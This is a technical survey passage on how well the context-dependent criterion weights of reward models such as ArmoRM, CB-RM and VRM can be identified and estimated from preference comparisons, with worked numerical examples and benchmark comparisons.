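Even with correct criterion scores, comparisons do not show weights directly. They show weights divided by the judges' noise. A judge who cares twice as much about everything, but is twice as erratic, makes the same choices with the same probabilities. Shen and colleagues write the probability as

p = σ(w·d / τ)

where a larger τ means noisier choices. Only β = w/τ affects p. If the weights are non-negative and sum to one, dividing β by its sum recovers them, and τ is one over that sum. With β = (2.1, 4.9), the sum is 7, the weights are (0.3, 0.7) and τ is 1/7. This does not work for CB-RM, whose weights can be negative and may sum to zero.

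Cleaning the data can also change the scale of the weights. Shen and colleagues collected each simulated judgement in both presentation orders and kept only the pairs on which the two agreed. If the two judgements are independent, this filtering squares the odds, so a preference of 73% becomes 88% and every entry of β doubles. The ratios between weights stay the same, but the weights imply more certainty than a judge would show when asked once.

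Numbers show how far ArmoRM's single learned scale can distort its weights when judges are less predictable about poems than about legal questions. Suppose that they value helpfulness and style equally on both, but are five times noisier about poems. In the Bradley-Terry formula, helpfulness and style each have an effective weight of 5 on legal questions and 1 on poems. With a scale of 10, the following gate outputs fit both:

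| | Helpfulness | Style | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| What judges value, on both kinds of prompt | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gate output for legal questions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gate output for poems | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Nearly all poems are equally safe, so weight on safety affects comparisons between them only by taking weight away from helpfulness and style. If one poem is ahead of another by 0.3 on helpfulness and 0.1 on style, weights of 0.8 on safety and 0.1 on each of the other criteria give the better poem a σ(10 × 0.04), or 60%, chance of being preferred, which matches how often judges prefer it. Weights of 0.5 on helpfulness and 0.5 on style would have given 88%. An auditor would see that the gate puts 80% of its weight on safety when it scores poetry, but that weight reflects only the judges' disagreement about poems.

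A separate scale for each prompt would remove the pressure to do this, but the weight on safety for poems would remain undetermined, because no pair of poems differs in safety. An auditor can still rely on the ratio of the helpfulness weight to the style weight, which is 1 in every row of the table.

A scale for each prompt needs its own evidence if nothing fixes the sum of the weights. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) subtracts a known margin m from each reward difference before dividing it by the prompt's scale q. For responses a, b and c, the rewards cancel around the loop:

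s_ab + s_bc − s_ac = −(m_ab + m_bc − m_ac) / q

where s_ab is the scaled score for a against b. If all three margins are 1 and the left-hand side is −0.5, then q = 2. One comparison can never identify q, and neither can any number of comparisons with margins of zero, which is what ordinary preference data provide.

Another remedy is to judge responses one at a time as well as in pairs. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) give each response a mean reward and its own standard deviation, and prove that pairwise comparisons cannot determine the scale the two share. They therefore add two yes-or-no labels per response, one for whether it exceeds a low threshold and one for whether it exceeds a high threshold. If the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response passes the low one 84% of the time and the high one 50% of the time, its mean and standard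 deviation must both be 1. If it passes them 69% and 50% of the time, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

In theory, these labels determine the scale, and the method improved predictions on four datasets where people disagree. In the experiments, though, the labels came from applying thresholds to the scores of other reward models or language-model judges, so the recovered scale depends on those scores as well as on the human annotators' judgments.

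### An unknown link function

The link function is the curve that turns a reward difference into a probability. So far it has been logistic, but if judges' choices follow a different curve, fitting a logistic model can distort even the ratios between weights. Suppose that judges give helpfulness and safety equal effective weights of 5, but choose at random one time in five. Some pairs differ only in helpfulness, by 0.2, and others only in safety, by 1.0. The random choices reduce how often judges prefer the better response from 73% to 68% for the helpfulness pairs and from 99% to 89% for the safety pairs. A logistic model fitted to the reduced rates gives helpfulness a weight of 3.9 but safety only 2.1, because random choices affect the clearest preferences most.

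Combining preferences from judges with different priorities also changes the curve, because an average of different logistic curves is not logistic. In their survey of the Bradley-Terry model, Fang and colleagues call such mixtures notoriously difficult to analyse.

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, shows how much of the reward preference data can determine when the link is completely unknown. If the data include enough triples of responses to the same prompt, with all three pairs compared, they determine the reward up to one positive scale and a shift for each prompt. A change in the link can offset stretching or squeezing of the reward differences, but the new differences must still add up. If a leads b by u, and b leads c by v, then a leads c by u + v, so any permitted stretching m must satisfy m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v). The only increasing functions that do so are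 straight lines through zero, which multiply every difference by the same positive constant.

With known criterion scores that vary in every direction, this is enough to determine the weights up to a common factor. The result assumes that all prompts share one link, so it does not cover noise that differs between legal questions and poems. *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) takes another approach, which requires a continuous variable with a positive coefficient and a wide enough range. Unlike a pass-or-fail item, a graded criterion could serve as this variable if developers were sure that judges always want more of it.

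### Attention and habit

Judges do not examine every pair equally closely. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models this with

log-odds = η + βΔ

where Δ is the reward difference that a judge would find after careful thought, β is the attention paid to the comparison (here a single number, zero or more), and η is a default, such as a habit of choosing the response shown first. A preference of 73% has log-odds of 1, and at least three quite different stories explain it:

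| Explanation | Δ | β | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| A careful judge sees a modest advantage | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A hurried judge mostly misses a large advantage | 4 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Habit outweighs a preference for the other response | −1 | 1 | 2 |

Xing proves that this is a general problem. If defaults can take any value, every reward function fits every set of choice probabilities. If there are no defaults, any reward function that agrees with the majority on each pair still fits, given suitable attention for each pair. A larger network or more comparisons cannot help, because each comparison depends on the three quantities only through η + βΔ.

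The distortion can reverse a ranking. In Xing's example, responses A, B and C should receive rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Judges prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time, because they pay most attention when comparing B with C. Most judges prefer the better response in every pair, yet the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model ranks B above A because B's high win rate against C raises its reward.

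Xing's attention applies to a whole comparison, but judges probably also notice some criteria more easily than others, so a fitted weight would reflect both how much judges care about a criterion and how well they can see it. Suppose judges give correctness a weight of 0.6 and style a weight of 0.4, but register only a quarter of any difference in correctness. The effective weights are 0.15 and 0.40, or 0.27 and 0.73 when rescaled to sum to 1. An auditor might wrongly conclude that the judges care more about style than correctness. The error would be worst on difficult technical prompts, where correctness is hardest to check, so it could easily be mistaken for a real effect of context.

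Some restrictions remove the ambiguity. If attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, it only rescales the reward. If attention varies between prompts but not within them, each prompt has its own scale, but the ratios between its weights can still be determined. A habit of picking the first response adds η to the log-odds in one order and subtracts it in the other, so showing each pair in both orders exposes the habit, and averaging the two log-odds cancels it. Showing both orders does not help with a habit such as preferring familiar formats, because that preference applies to the response in either position. A Bradley-Terry model can represent such a habit as part of the reward.

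Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous language models. Under the Bradley-Terry model, log-odds add up to zero around any loop of comparisons. Across 15,001 votes on 32 models, inconsistency around loops made up 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, compared with the 2.5% expected from chance (p = 0.008). Counting ties as half a win for each side weakened the result to p = 0.06. The votes combine many prompts and many people, which can create this inconsistency without uneven attention. The data are therefore some evidence against a single reward scale for these models, but they do not show that attention is the reason.

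### Data that restore identifiability

Labels for the criteria remove the matrix ambiguity. If ratings fix what each score measures before the gate is trained on comparisons, as in ArmoRM, A must be the identity matrix. Labels restrict A less firmly when their loss is traded off against the preference loss, as in CB-RM. Even with labels, the data cannot identify separate weights for criteria whose scores don't vary separately. For example, if raters always give helpfulness and correctness the same score, the weights (0.7, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.7) are indistinguishable.

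Researchers can find the weights for a prompt by designing pairs of answers that differ on one criterion at a time. Suppose that two answers differ only in helpfulness, by 0.5, and judges prefer the more helpful one 68% of the time. Two other answers to the same prompt differ only in safety, also by 0.5, and judges prefer the safer one 85% of the time. The log-odds are about 0.75 and 1.73, so the weights are in a ratio of about 3 to 7. The noise level cancels out of this ratio if it is the same for both pairs. With K criteria, K such pairs, one for each criterion, determine all the weights for that prompt up to scale.

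Such pairs can be hard to find or write. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (2026) selects pairs in which the difference on one criterion accounts for much of the difference in overall quality, because a random pair may differ mostly in fluency or formatting. Some criteria also overlap by definition. If an answer has to be correct to count as helpful, it may be better to merge helpfulness and correctness and report their combined weight. Designed pairs also do not remove the attention problem unless the judges can see the difference. For example, a pair that differs by one false date tests how much judges value accuracy only if they check the date.

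A judge's errors about two responses may be correlated, for instance because both responses rely on the same obscure claim. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that, if the errors are Gaussian, asking judges to pick the best of three responses provides enough information to recover both the average rewards and the correlations, while pairwise choices do not.

Measures of preference strength are another source of information. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses how long a judge takes to decide, assuming that quick choices usually reflect strong preferences. Because some people decide faster than others, it ranks comparisons by speed only within groups, such as one judge's comparisons, and trains the reward model to reproduce both the rankings and the choices. In simulations with artificial response times, the method needed 61% to 83% as much data to match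 an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, unlimited choices would determine the reward differences anyway, so strength data only reduce the number of choices needed. They could do more when noise or attention varies.

Xing's second case study supports that idea. It reanalyses an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, so the true size of every difference is known. The same difference affected some people's choices six times as strongly as others'. A single choice gave almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits), while the response time gave 0.035 bits. Average response times fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good to 1.4 seconds at the largest difference.

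Judging bars is much simpler than judging two long answers, where a fast choice can also mean that the judge barely read them. Eye tracking might distinguish a strong preference from a quick glance. In the same experiment, an extra second looking at one bar was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, about as much as one step in quality. But people may look longer at an option because they are already leaning towards it.

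## How precisely the weights can be estimated

Preference datasets often contain only one comparison per prompt, which gives almost no information about that prompt's weights. If the judge chose a response that was safer but less helpful, the fit keeps improving as the safety weight grows, so no finite weight fits best.

Repeating the comparison reduces the error in the estimated weights slowly. In a logistic model, a pair of responses that differ by 0.3 on a criterion adds at most 0.25 × 0.3² = 0.0225 to the information about that criterion's weight, and the standard error is one over the square root of the total information. If the effective weight (the weight times the model's scale) is 3, reducing the standard error to 0.3 takes about 500 comparisons. It takes nine times as many if the criterion has a 0.943 correlation with another, as correctness has with helpfulness in HelpSteer2. Developers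 do not collect thousands of judgements on every prompt, so most of the evidence about a prompt's weights has to come from other prompts.

### Borrowing from similar prompts

Sports statisticians have the same problem when teams improve and decline over a season and each date has only a few matches. Bong, Li and colleagues smooth the record of wins over time in *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2020), so that a match counts most on its own date and less on dates further away. They then fit an ordinary Bradley-Terry model at each date. A team can still receive a score for a round it didn't play in.

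The same idea, known as local likelihood, works for prompts. Each prompt needs a position z, such as an embedding (a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text). For comparison i, let Δc_i be the chosen response's criterion scores minus the rejected response's. To estimate the weights at a prompt with position z₀:

1. Give each comparison an influence k_i that shrinks as the distance between z_i and z₀ grows. A bandwidth h sets how quickly it shrinks.
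2. Start with all weights w at zero.
3. Compute q_i = σ(w·Δc_i), the probability that the current weights assign to the judge's actual choice.
4. Replace w by w + [Σ k_i q_i(1−q_i) Δc_i Δc_i′]⁻¹ Σ k_i (1−q_i) Δc_i.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until w stops changing.

The weights w can be estimated by using Newton's method to maximize the sum of k_i log σ(w·Δc_i). This is the usual Bradley-Terry fit, except that k_i makes nearby comparisons count more. To choose the bandwidth h, a researcher can leave out some comparisons and see which value predicts them best.

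The fit can still fail if some combination of criteria favours the winner in every nearby comparison, because the weights then grow without limit. For teams rather than criteria, Bong and colleagues prove that their fit has a unique solution if, however the teams are divided into two groups, each group has a smoothed win over the other.

Splines fit the whole weight function at once. Each w_k(z) is a sum of fixed, simple curves, B₁(z) to B_M(z), each multiplied by a coefficient. One ordinary logistic regression, with the products B_m(z)Δc_k as inputs, estimates all the coefficients. Ten curves and ten criteria require 100 coefficients, but covering every combination of ten curves along each of ten context variables would require ten billion per criterion.

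Backfitting avoids that explosion by treating each weight as a sum of functions, each of a single context variable. It estimates one function at a time while holding the others fixed, and cycles through them until the estimates stop changing.

A neural gate also uses data from other prompts to estimate a prompt's weights, but training determines which prompts it treats as similar. Wang and colleagues trained ArmoRM's gate, which has about 6.3 million parameters, on about a million comparisons. Its weights may still be accurate, but the size of the dataset alone doesn't guarantee that.

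### How the context's dimension limits precision

As with the range of days in the Hong Kong study, a wider bandwidth reduces noise but blurs real differences in the weights, which adds bias. From here on, let d be the number of context variables and p the smoothness of the weight functions, roughly the number of derivatives they have. A window of width h in every direction captures about nh^d of n comparisons, so the noise is about 1/√(nh^d). The bias is about h^p. The best bandwidth balances the two, which gives an error of about

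n^(−p/(2p+d))

No method can do better for every function of that smoothness. To halve the error, a developer needs 2^(2+d/p) times as much data:

| Context variables (d) | Data needed to halve the error, with p = 2 |
|---|---|
| None (constant weights) | 4 times |
| 1 | 5.7 times |
| 3 | 11 times |
| 10 | 128 times |
| 50 | 134 million times |
| 4,096 | about 10^617 times |

Bong and colleagues' results fit this pattern. They use one context variable, time, and assume only that win probabilities don't change too abruptly, which corresponds to p = 1. Halving the error then takes eight times as many matches, apart from logarithmic factors and the effect of uneven schedules.

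The last row is the size of the hidden state that ArmoRM's gate reads. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Lee, Sun and Liu, 2024) gives the same size, 4,096, for InstructGPT's reward model, and 12,288 for the largest GPT-3. In spaces with this many dimensions, almost no prompts are close to each other in every dimension. If a million prompts were spread evenly over just ten dimensions, a window covering a tenth of the range in each would contain 0.0001 prompts on average. To capture 500 prompts, the window would have to cover 47% of each range, and those prompts would no longer be very similar.

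These figures describe the worst case. Real prompts do not fill the embedding space evenly, and the true weights may depend on only a few properties, such as whether a request is dangerous. A gate that found those properties could estimate the weights far more precisely than the table suggests. But expecting precise weights from an embedding with thousands of dimensions requires some assumption beyond smoothness about how the weights vary.

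### Ways around the rate

One such assumption is that each context variable affects the weights separately. In *Flexible Generalized Varying Coefficient Regression Models*, Lee, Mammen and Park (2012) study coefficients that are sums of one-variable functions, in models that can include a logistic link. They prove that each function can be estimated at the one-dimensional rate, regardless of how many functions the model has. With p = 2, halving the error takes 5.7 times the data, although extra variables still make the error larger to begin with. Their theory covers spline and penalized fits as well as smooth backfitting.

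The drawback is that context variables cannot interact. If a prompt's hazard and the user's expertise each shift the safety weight, a given increase in hazard must shift it by the same amount for a toxicologist and a child. The method also needs context variables that are individually meaningful. Summing a separate function of each of 4,096 embedding coordinates would be odd, because individual coordinates rarely mean anything.

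Lee, Sun and Liu assume instead that a few hidden factors link context to features. Their reward is x′Θφ, where x describes a user, φ describes the prompt and response, and Θ is a matrix of rank r. If x were a prompt embedding and φ the criterion scores, the gate's weights would be linear in the embedding. With 4,096 embedding coordinates and 19 criteria, an unrestricted matrix has 77,824 entries. At rank 3, the method needs at most (4,096 + 19) × 3 = 12,345 parameters. The reduction is only about sixfold because there are few criteria.

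The method writes Θ as a product of two thin matrices and improves each in turn by gradient descent. It then uses a second part of the data to re-estimate the parameters in the smaller space and build a confidence set around them. The error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. The method then chooses the policy whose lowest average reward across the confidence set is highest, which discourages reliance on poorly estimated rewards.

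In simulations by Lee, Sun and Liu, the low-rank method came closer to the best possible policy than methods without the rank restriction, though its advantage narrowed as the true rank rose from 1 to 5. It also did better on PersonalLLM, a dataset in which ten reward models score eight responses to each prompt. But Lee, Sun and Liu simulated the users and generated their preferences from a low-rank matrix they had built. The experiment therefore shows that the method works when preferences have low rank, but doesn't test whether real preferences do.

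Neural networks can exploit a different kind of simplicity, where a function is built in steps that each use only a few inputs. For example, the safety weight might depend on a hazard level, which depends on the substance and the quantity mentioned, each of which depends on a few features of the text. The rate at which the error shrinks with more data can then depend on the number of inputs to the largest step instead of the total number of inputs. *Image Response Regression via Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves error bounds of this kind for varying coefficients in brain scans. The context there is a position in the brain, with two or three coordinates, and a single scan may cover 262,144 positions. A gate's context has thousands of coordinates, and the prompts are thinly scattered across that space. Nobody can tell from an embedding alone whether the true weights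 have a suitable structure.

The simplest solution is to sort prompts into coarse categories, such as medical questions or poems, and give each category constant weights. If UltraFeedback's 64,000 prompts were divided equally among 20 categories, with one comparison per prompt, each category would have 3,200 comparisons. In the earlier example, the standard error of a weight of 3 would then be about 0.12, or about 0.36 for a criterion that closely tracks another. If the true weights vary within a category, the estimate will approach a kind of average, and more data will not reveal the variation. An auditor can still name the prompts that the average covers.

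### Confidence intervals for averages

*Deep Learning for Individual Heterogeneity* (Farrell, Liang and Misra, 2026) shows how to put confidence intervals on coefficients that a neural network estimates. The network maps a person's characteristics to coefficients, which then enter a standard economic model. For a yes-or-no choice, this is nearly the same design as a gate with fixed criterion scores. Farrell and colleagues prove that the network achieves the rate above, apart from logarithmic factors. In that rate, d counts only the continuous context variables. Adding criteria does not increase d, because the model already specifies how coefficients and criteria combine.

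An auditor might want to estimate the average safety weight over all medical prompts. Averaging the gate's outputs is the simplest method, but the estimate then includes the gate's errors. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) explains this problem for rankings of language models. A simple average keeps any bias in the fitted preferences, so a confidence interval around it may contain the true value less often than intended.

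Farrell and colleagues correct the average with choices that the network did not see in training. For a pair of responses with score differences Δc, now taken as first minus second, their formula becomes

corrected weights = ŵ(x) + Λ(x)⁻¹ Δc (y − q)

where ŵ(x) is the network's estimate, y is 1 if the judge chose the first response and 0 otherwise, and q is the predicted probability of that choice. The matrix Λ(x) is the average of q(1−q)ΔcΔc′ at prompts like x, and it measures how informative comparisons there are.

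Suppose a single criterion has an estimated weight of 2 and a score difference of 0.5, so that q = σ(1) = 73%, and Λ is 0.05. If the judge chooses the first response, the corrected weight is 2 + 0.5 × 0.27/0.05 = 4.7. If the judge chooses the second, it is −5.3. When the true weight is 2, the corrected weights average 2. When the true weight is 3, judges choose the first response 82% of the time and the average rises to about 2.9, so the correction removes most of the error.

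The full procedure, cross-fitting, divides the data into several parts. It trains the network on all parts but one, computes corrected weights on the part left out, and repeats this for every part. The estimate is the mean of all the corrected weights, and their spread determines the interval's width. In the example, the corrected weights have a standard deviation of about 4.4, so 10,000 of them give a standard error of 0.044.

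The correction can change an estimate substantially. In data on loan offers in South Africa, Farrell and colleagues estimated the average profit from offering each customer a personalized interest rate. The corrected estimate, $0.0495 per dollar offered, fell outside the uncorrected method's interval.

The theory still requires the network's error to shrink faster than n^(−1/4). Under the standard rate, p must therefore exceed d/2. With p = 2, the theory covers at most three continuous context variables, and a 4,096-dimensional embedding would require weight functions with more than 2,048 derivatives. Averages are easier to estimate than individual weights, but estimating them also requires assuming a simpler structure, not just smoothness. Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that high dimensions limit their theory and that existing results for networks with simpler structures do not cover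 models like theirs.

Whether an auditor needs an interval depends on the question. Farrell and colleagues point out that a firm planning to use its estimated prices can treat those prices as fixed when it predicts profits. Similarly, the safety weight that a trained gate outputs for a given prompt has no sampling error. The auditor faces uncertainty when using that weight to estimate the judges' priorities or to predict what a gate trained on new comparisons would output.

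### Why one prompt is harder

The correction does not help with an individual prompt. In the example, a true weight of 2 produced corrected values of 4.7 and −5.3, which are useful only in large numbers. *Fisher Random Walk* (Zhang, Belloni and colleagues, 2025) derives confidence intervals for how much better one language model is than another on a domain of prompts, but requires the domain to have a positive probability. Medical questions meet this requirement, but a single exact wording effectively does not, because the possible wordings are endless.

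An interval for one prompt has to be computed from data on neighbouring prompts, and the bandwidth that gives the smallest error is a bad choice for intervals. At that bandwidth, the bias is roughly √(d/2p) standard errors. With p = 2 and one context variable (d = 1), that is half a standard error, and a nominal 95% interval contains the true weight about 92% of the time. With ten variables, coverage falls to about 65%. Narrowing the bandwidth reduces the bias but leaves fewer comparisons, so an interval with the stated coverage has to be wider. This trade-off also applies to methods designed to give intervals for individual points, including a type of random forest that Farrell and colleagues discuss.

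Differences between judges widen the intervals further. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) shows that, for a reward model with a fixed set of parameters, estimating these differences adds a term to the variance. An interval calculated as if all judges were alike will usually be too narrow.

### Testing whether a weight varies

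Before estimating how the safety weight changes with the prompt, a researcher can test whether it changes at all. They fit one model with a constant safety weight and another in which the weight varies, then measure how much better the second fits. A more flexible model nearly always fits its training data better, so they also use the constant model to simulate many sets of choices for the same prompts and responses, and refit both models to each set. If the real improvement in fit exceeds 95% of the simulated ones, a constant weight is an implausible explanation.

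A significant result may mean only that judges are noisier on some prompts, as in the example of poems and legal questions. Testing the ratio of two weights avoids this problem, as long as the noise affects both equally.

Comparing averages between groups is simpler. If the effective safety weight averages 3.0 on hazardous prompts and 2.0 on algebra, each with a standard error of 0.2 from separate data, the difference of 1.0 has a standard error of about 0.28, so it is clear evidence that the weight varies. But running many of these tests produces false alarms. With 19 criteria and 20 categories there are 380 averages to check, and a 5% threshold would flag about 19 of them even if nothing varied. Zhang, Belloni and colleagues use a simulation method that limits the chance of even one false alarm across many comparisons.

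Wang and colleagues' fixed-weight version of ArmoRM was less accurate, but that comparison does not identify which of the 19 weights needed to vary.

Researchers may also want to know which criteria matter in which contexts. Zhang, Li and colleagues penalize the size of the coefficients when training their network, then set every coefficient below a cutoff to zero. They prove that this finds the right brain regions as the data grow, provided that the true non-zero effects are not tiny. For a reward model, the cutoff should apply to each criterion's typical contribution to the reward instead of its raw weight. Selection works badly when two criteria are nearly the same. For example, the penalty may keep helpfulness and drop correctness in one sample, then keep correctness and drop helpfulness in the next.

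None of these tests checks whether a weighted sum of the criteria is the right model. Farrell and colleagues suggest testing the varying-coefficient form against an unrestricted function of the same variables, but leave the theory for that test to future research.

### What published models report

No prompt-gated reward model appears to have been published with confidence intervals for its weights. ArmoRM and CB-RM output a single number for each weight. CB-RM's Gaussians describe its criterion scores, and Laguna and colleagues report no uncertainty for the weights. Hong and colleagues model uncertainty about preferences, but their reward model has no criterion weights.

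VRM comes closest to measuring the precision of the weights with its Dirichlet distributions, but their spread is not a confidence interval, because it depends partly on the default distribution and the supervision and leaves out the uncertainty in the network's parameters. Liu and colleagues report accuracy and win rates, but not whether the distributions are wide enough. They could check this by simulating judges with known weights and counting how often the inferred distributions cover those weights.

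Retraining the gate on random resamples of the comparisons would take little compute and give a first estimate of how much the weights vary. For ArmoRM, only the gate would need retraining. If the safety weight for a prompt ranged from 0.2 to 0.6 across the resamples, a value of 0.4 would be too imprecise to support much interpretation. Close agreement would be weaker evidence that the weight is accurate, because all the gates could share the same bias.

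### VRM's generalization bound

Liu and colleagues also offer a theoretical guarantee, a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. They state that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √[(D + ln(1/δ) + (5/2) ln N + 8) / (2N − 1)]

N is the number of training comparisons, and the error is how often the model fails to score the preferred response higher. D is the sum of the three KL terms from VRM's training objective over all the comparisons.

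The bound's penalty for complexity does not vanish as the sample grows, because the divergence D grows with the data. If the average divergence per comparison is κ, then D = κN, and the penalty approaches √(κ/2) however large N becomes. Liu and colleagues conclude that a large enough sample makes the bound tight, with only a small penalty for complexity. This would be true without D, since the other terms would add only 1.7 percentage points with 64,000 comparisons and 95% confidence.

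Even moderate variation in the weights makes this term large. For example, suppose two criteria have Dirichlet parameters of (7, 3) on harmless prompts and (3, 7) on hazardous ones, and the default treats all weights as equally likely. The divergence is then about 0.60 for every prompt, which adds 55 percentage points to the bound. A model with a training error of 5% would get a bound of 60%, above the 50% error of random guessing, even before counting the features.

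Changing the default cannot solve this. Even with the best default, which is the average of the inferred distributions, the remaining divergence equals the mutual information between the prompt and the weights. This is zero only if every prompt has the same distribution of weights, so the bound penalizes the variation that a gate is supposed to provide.

The features make the problem worse. Under the default distributions, the features of preferred and rejected responses are drawn in the same way, so the model is wrong at least half the time. By Pinsker's inequality, moving from one distribution to another with a KL divergence of κ can change the probability of any event by at most √(κ/2). Reducing the training error from 50% therefore adds a penalty at least as large as the reduction, so the right-hand side of the bound can never fall below 50%, whatever the data.

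Liu and colleagues also claim that VRM has a tighter bound than an ordinary reward model, arguing that the ordinary model's divergence is fixed and cannot be optimized. They do not calculate the divergence for either model. The theorem concerns errors in predicting preferences, so even a tight bound would not limit the error in the weights.

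## Accuracy compared with black-box models

In most published comparisons, reward models with named criteria are more accurate than black-box models, but they often had extra training data. One would otherwise expect them to lose some accuracy, because they can predict preferences only from what reaches their criterion scores, whereas a black-box model can use any helpful information in its hidden state.

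### ArmoRM and the model it came from

Each test in *RewardBench* (2024) consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. A model passes if it scores the chosen response higher, so guessing gives 50%. The overall score averages four categories and, at half weight, some older datasets called prior sets. Wang and colleagues compared ArmoRM with the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its frozen layers:

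| Category | Black-box model | ArmoRM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 96.9 | −2.5 |
| Chat Hard | 65.1 | 76.8 | +11.7 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 92.2 | +4.4 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 97.3 | +10.9 |
| Prior sets | 74.9 | 74.3 | −0.6 |
| Overall | 83.6 | 89.0 | +5.4 |

This made ArmoRM the top-ranked open model on the benchmark in 2024. Because the layers stayed frozen, both models compute their scores from the same hidden states. Those states must already have contained information that the black-box model's single output did not use.

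Most of ArmoRM's gain over the black-box model came from the gate. The version with named criteria and fixed weights scored 84.9, which was 1.3 points higher than the black-box model, and adding the gate raised the score by another 4.1. On Chat Hard, the fixed-weight version scored 62.3, slightly below the black-box model, so named criteria alone did not help there.

This division is rough because ArmoRM also learned from ratings in eight datasets and about a million comparisons. Even the gate's share may partly come from the data, since a neural network can learn far more from the comparisons than 19 fixed weights can. A fair control would be a black-box model trained on the same ratings and comparisons, but Wang and colleagues' results table doesn't include one. It does include a black-box model of the same size that reads both responses at once. That model reached 94.7% on reasoning, so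 most of ArmoRM's gain in that category is possible without named criteria.

The benchmark may also have favoured ArmoRM. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) points out that GPT-4 decided the correct answers for some Chat Hard prompts, which helps reward models trained on GPT-4's judgements. ArmoRM learned five of its criteria from GPT-4's ratings. But the fixed-weight version had the same criteria and gained nothing on Chat Hard, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

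### VRM and an ordinary reward model

The comparison for VRM is cleaner, because Liu and colleagues started both models from Qwen3-4B. On a cleaned version of UltraFeedback, the ordinary reward model predicted 88.98% of preferences correctly and VRM 92.36%, which is about 31% fewer errors. VRM was also ahead in all four main RewardBench categories:

| Category | Ordinary reward model | VRM |
|---|---|---|
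| Chat | 94.0 | 97.1 |
| Chat Hard | 93.0 | 94.2 |
| Safety | 76.7 | 85.4 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 89.7 |

The named criteria probably contributed little to this, since VRM was about as accurate without the supervision that gives its weights their names. It more likely came from other parts of the design, such as the random draws and the penalties that keep the weights and features close to their defaults. Liu and colleagues report no error bars, so it is hard to say how much the smaller differences would vary between training runs.

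They also used each reward model to train two policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. GPT-4o then judged the policies' answers:

| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | Qwen2.5-7B, VRM | Qwen3-8B, ordinary | Qwen3-8B, VRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, win rate (%) | 39.5 | 45.3 | 44.8 | 48.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | 39.8 | 50.4 | 55.3 | 52.0 |
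| Arena-Hard, win rate (%) | 55.3 | 65.5 | 60.4 | 84.0 |
| Arena-Hard, style-controlled (%) | 48.9 | 57.2 | 71.9 | 82.0 |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 7.81 | 7.98 | 8.44 | 8.58 |

The ordinary reward model did better than VRM on one measure, AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate for Qwen3-8B. VRM led by 3.4 points before the correction for length and trailed by 3.3 after it, which suggests that its lead came from longer answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, the same correction widened VRM's lead, so VRM does not consistently favour longer answers.

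The largest gap, 23.6 points on Arena-Hard, may be partly due to a weak baseline. On that benchmark, PPO with the ordinary reward model scored ten points below the 70.8% reached by direct preference optimization, a simpler method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

### Fixed weights as a rival to the gate

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *ENCORE* against using a gate to learn weights. They say that a gate needs additional training data, that its nonlinear layers hide how much each criterion matters, and that learned weights often transfer poorly to new datasets.

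Their own model scores responses on ten safety rules, such as avoiding stereotypes, and gives each rule one fixed weight. To build it, they had Llama3-70B-Instruct rate the responses in about 70,000 comparisons on every rule, and trained an eight-billion-parameter model to reproduce the ratings. For each rule they then computed the entropy H_k of its ratings, which is zero if all responses get the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common. The weights are

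w_k = e^(−H_k/2) / Σ_j e^(−H_j/2)

Rules with lower entropy get more weight. For example, two rules with entropies of 0.5 and 1.5 would get weights of 0.62 and 0.38. The idea came from observing that, among the ten rules, those with higher entropy predicted human preferences less accurately. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 in one dataset and −0.96 in the other.

Li and colleagues also trained a gate like ArmoRM's on the same ten rule scores. This is the comparison that ArmoRM's headline result lacks, because only the method of combining the scores changes. The percentages below are for RewardBench's safety tests:

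| Model | Dangerous prompts (Do Not Answer) | Harmless prompts that look dangerous | All safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box, same starting weights | 80.8 | 60.0 | 82.7 |
| Ten rules, equal weights | 79.4 | 70.4 | 85.5 |
| Ten rules, gate | 77.2 | 73.6 | 86.0 |
| Ten rules, entropy weights | 91.9 | 72.4 | 88.5 |

The gate gained only half a point over equal weights, far less than ArmoRM's gate gained over fixed weights. The two results are compatible because ArmoRM's criteria range from code style to honesty and their importance changes a lot between prompts, whereas all ten rules here concern safety. ArmoRM's gate also made little difference on safety.

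Entropy weights outperform the gate because of a single group of tests, Do Not Answer. The gate did slightly better on harmless prompts that look dangerous, where sensitivity to the prompt should help most. Li and colleagues tested the gate with one starting model and one training set, so their experiments do not show whether its weights transfer poorly.

The model with named rules was more accurate than the black-box model in this experiment, but it was also trained on ratings from a much larger language model. The improvement was not reliable either. With a different starting model, equal weights scored 77.7% and entropy weights scored 83.1%, compared with 79.3% for the corresponding black-box model.

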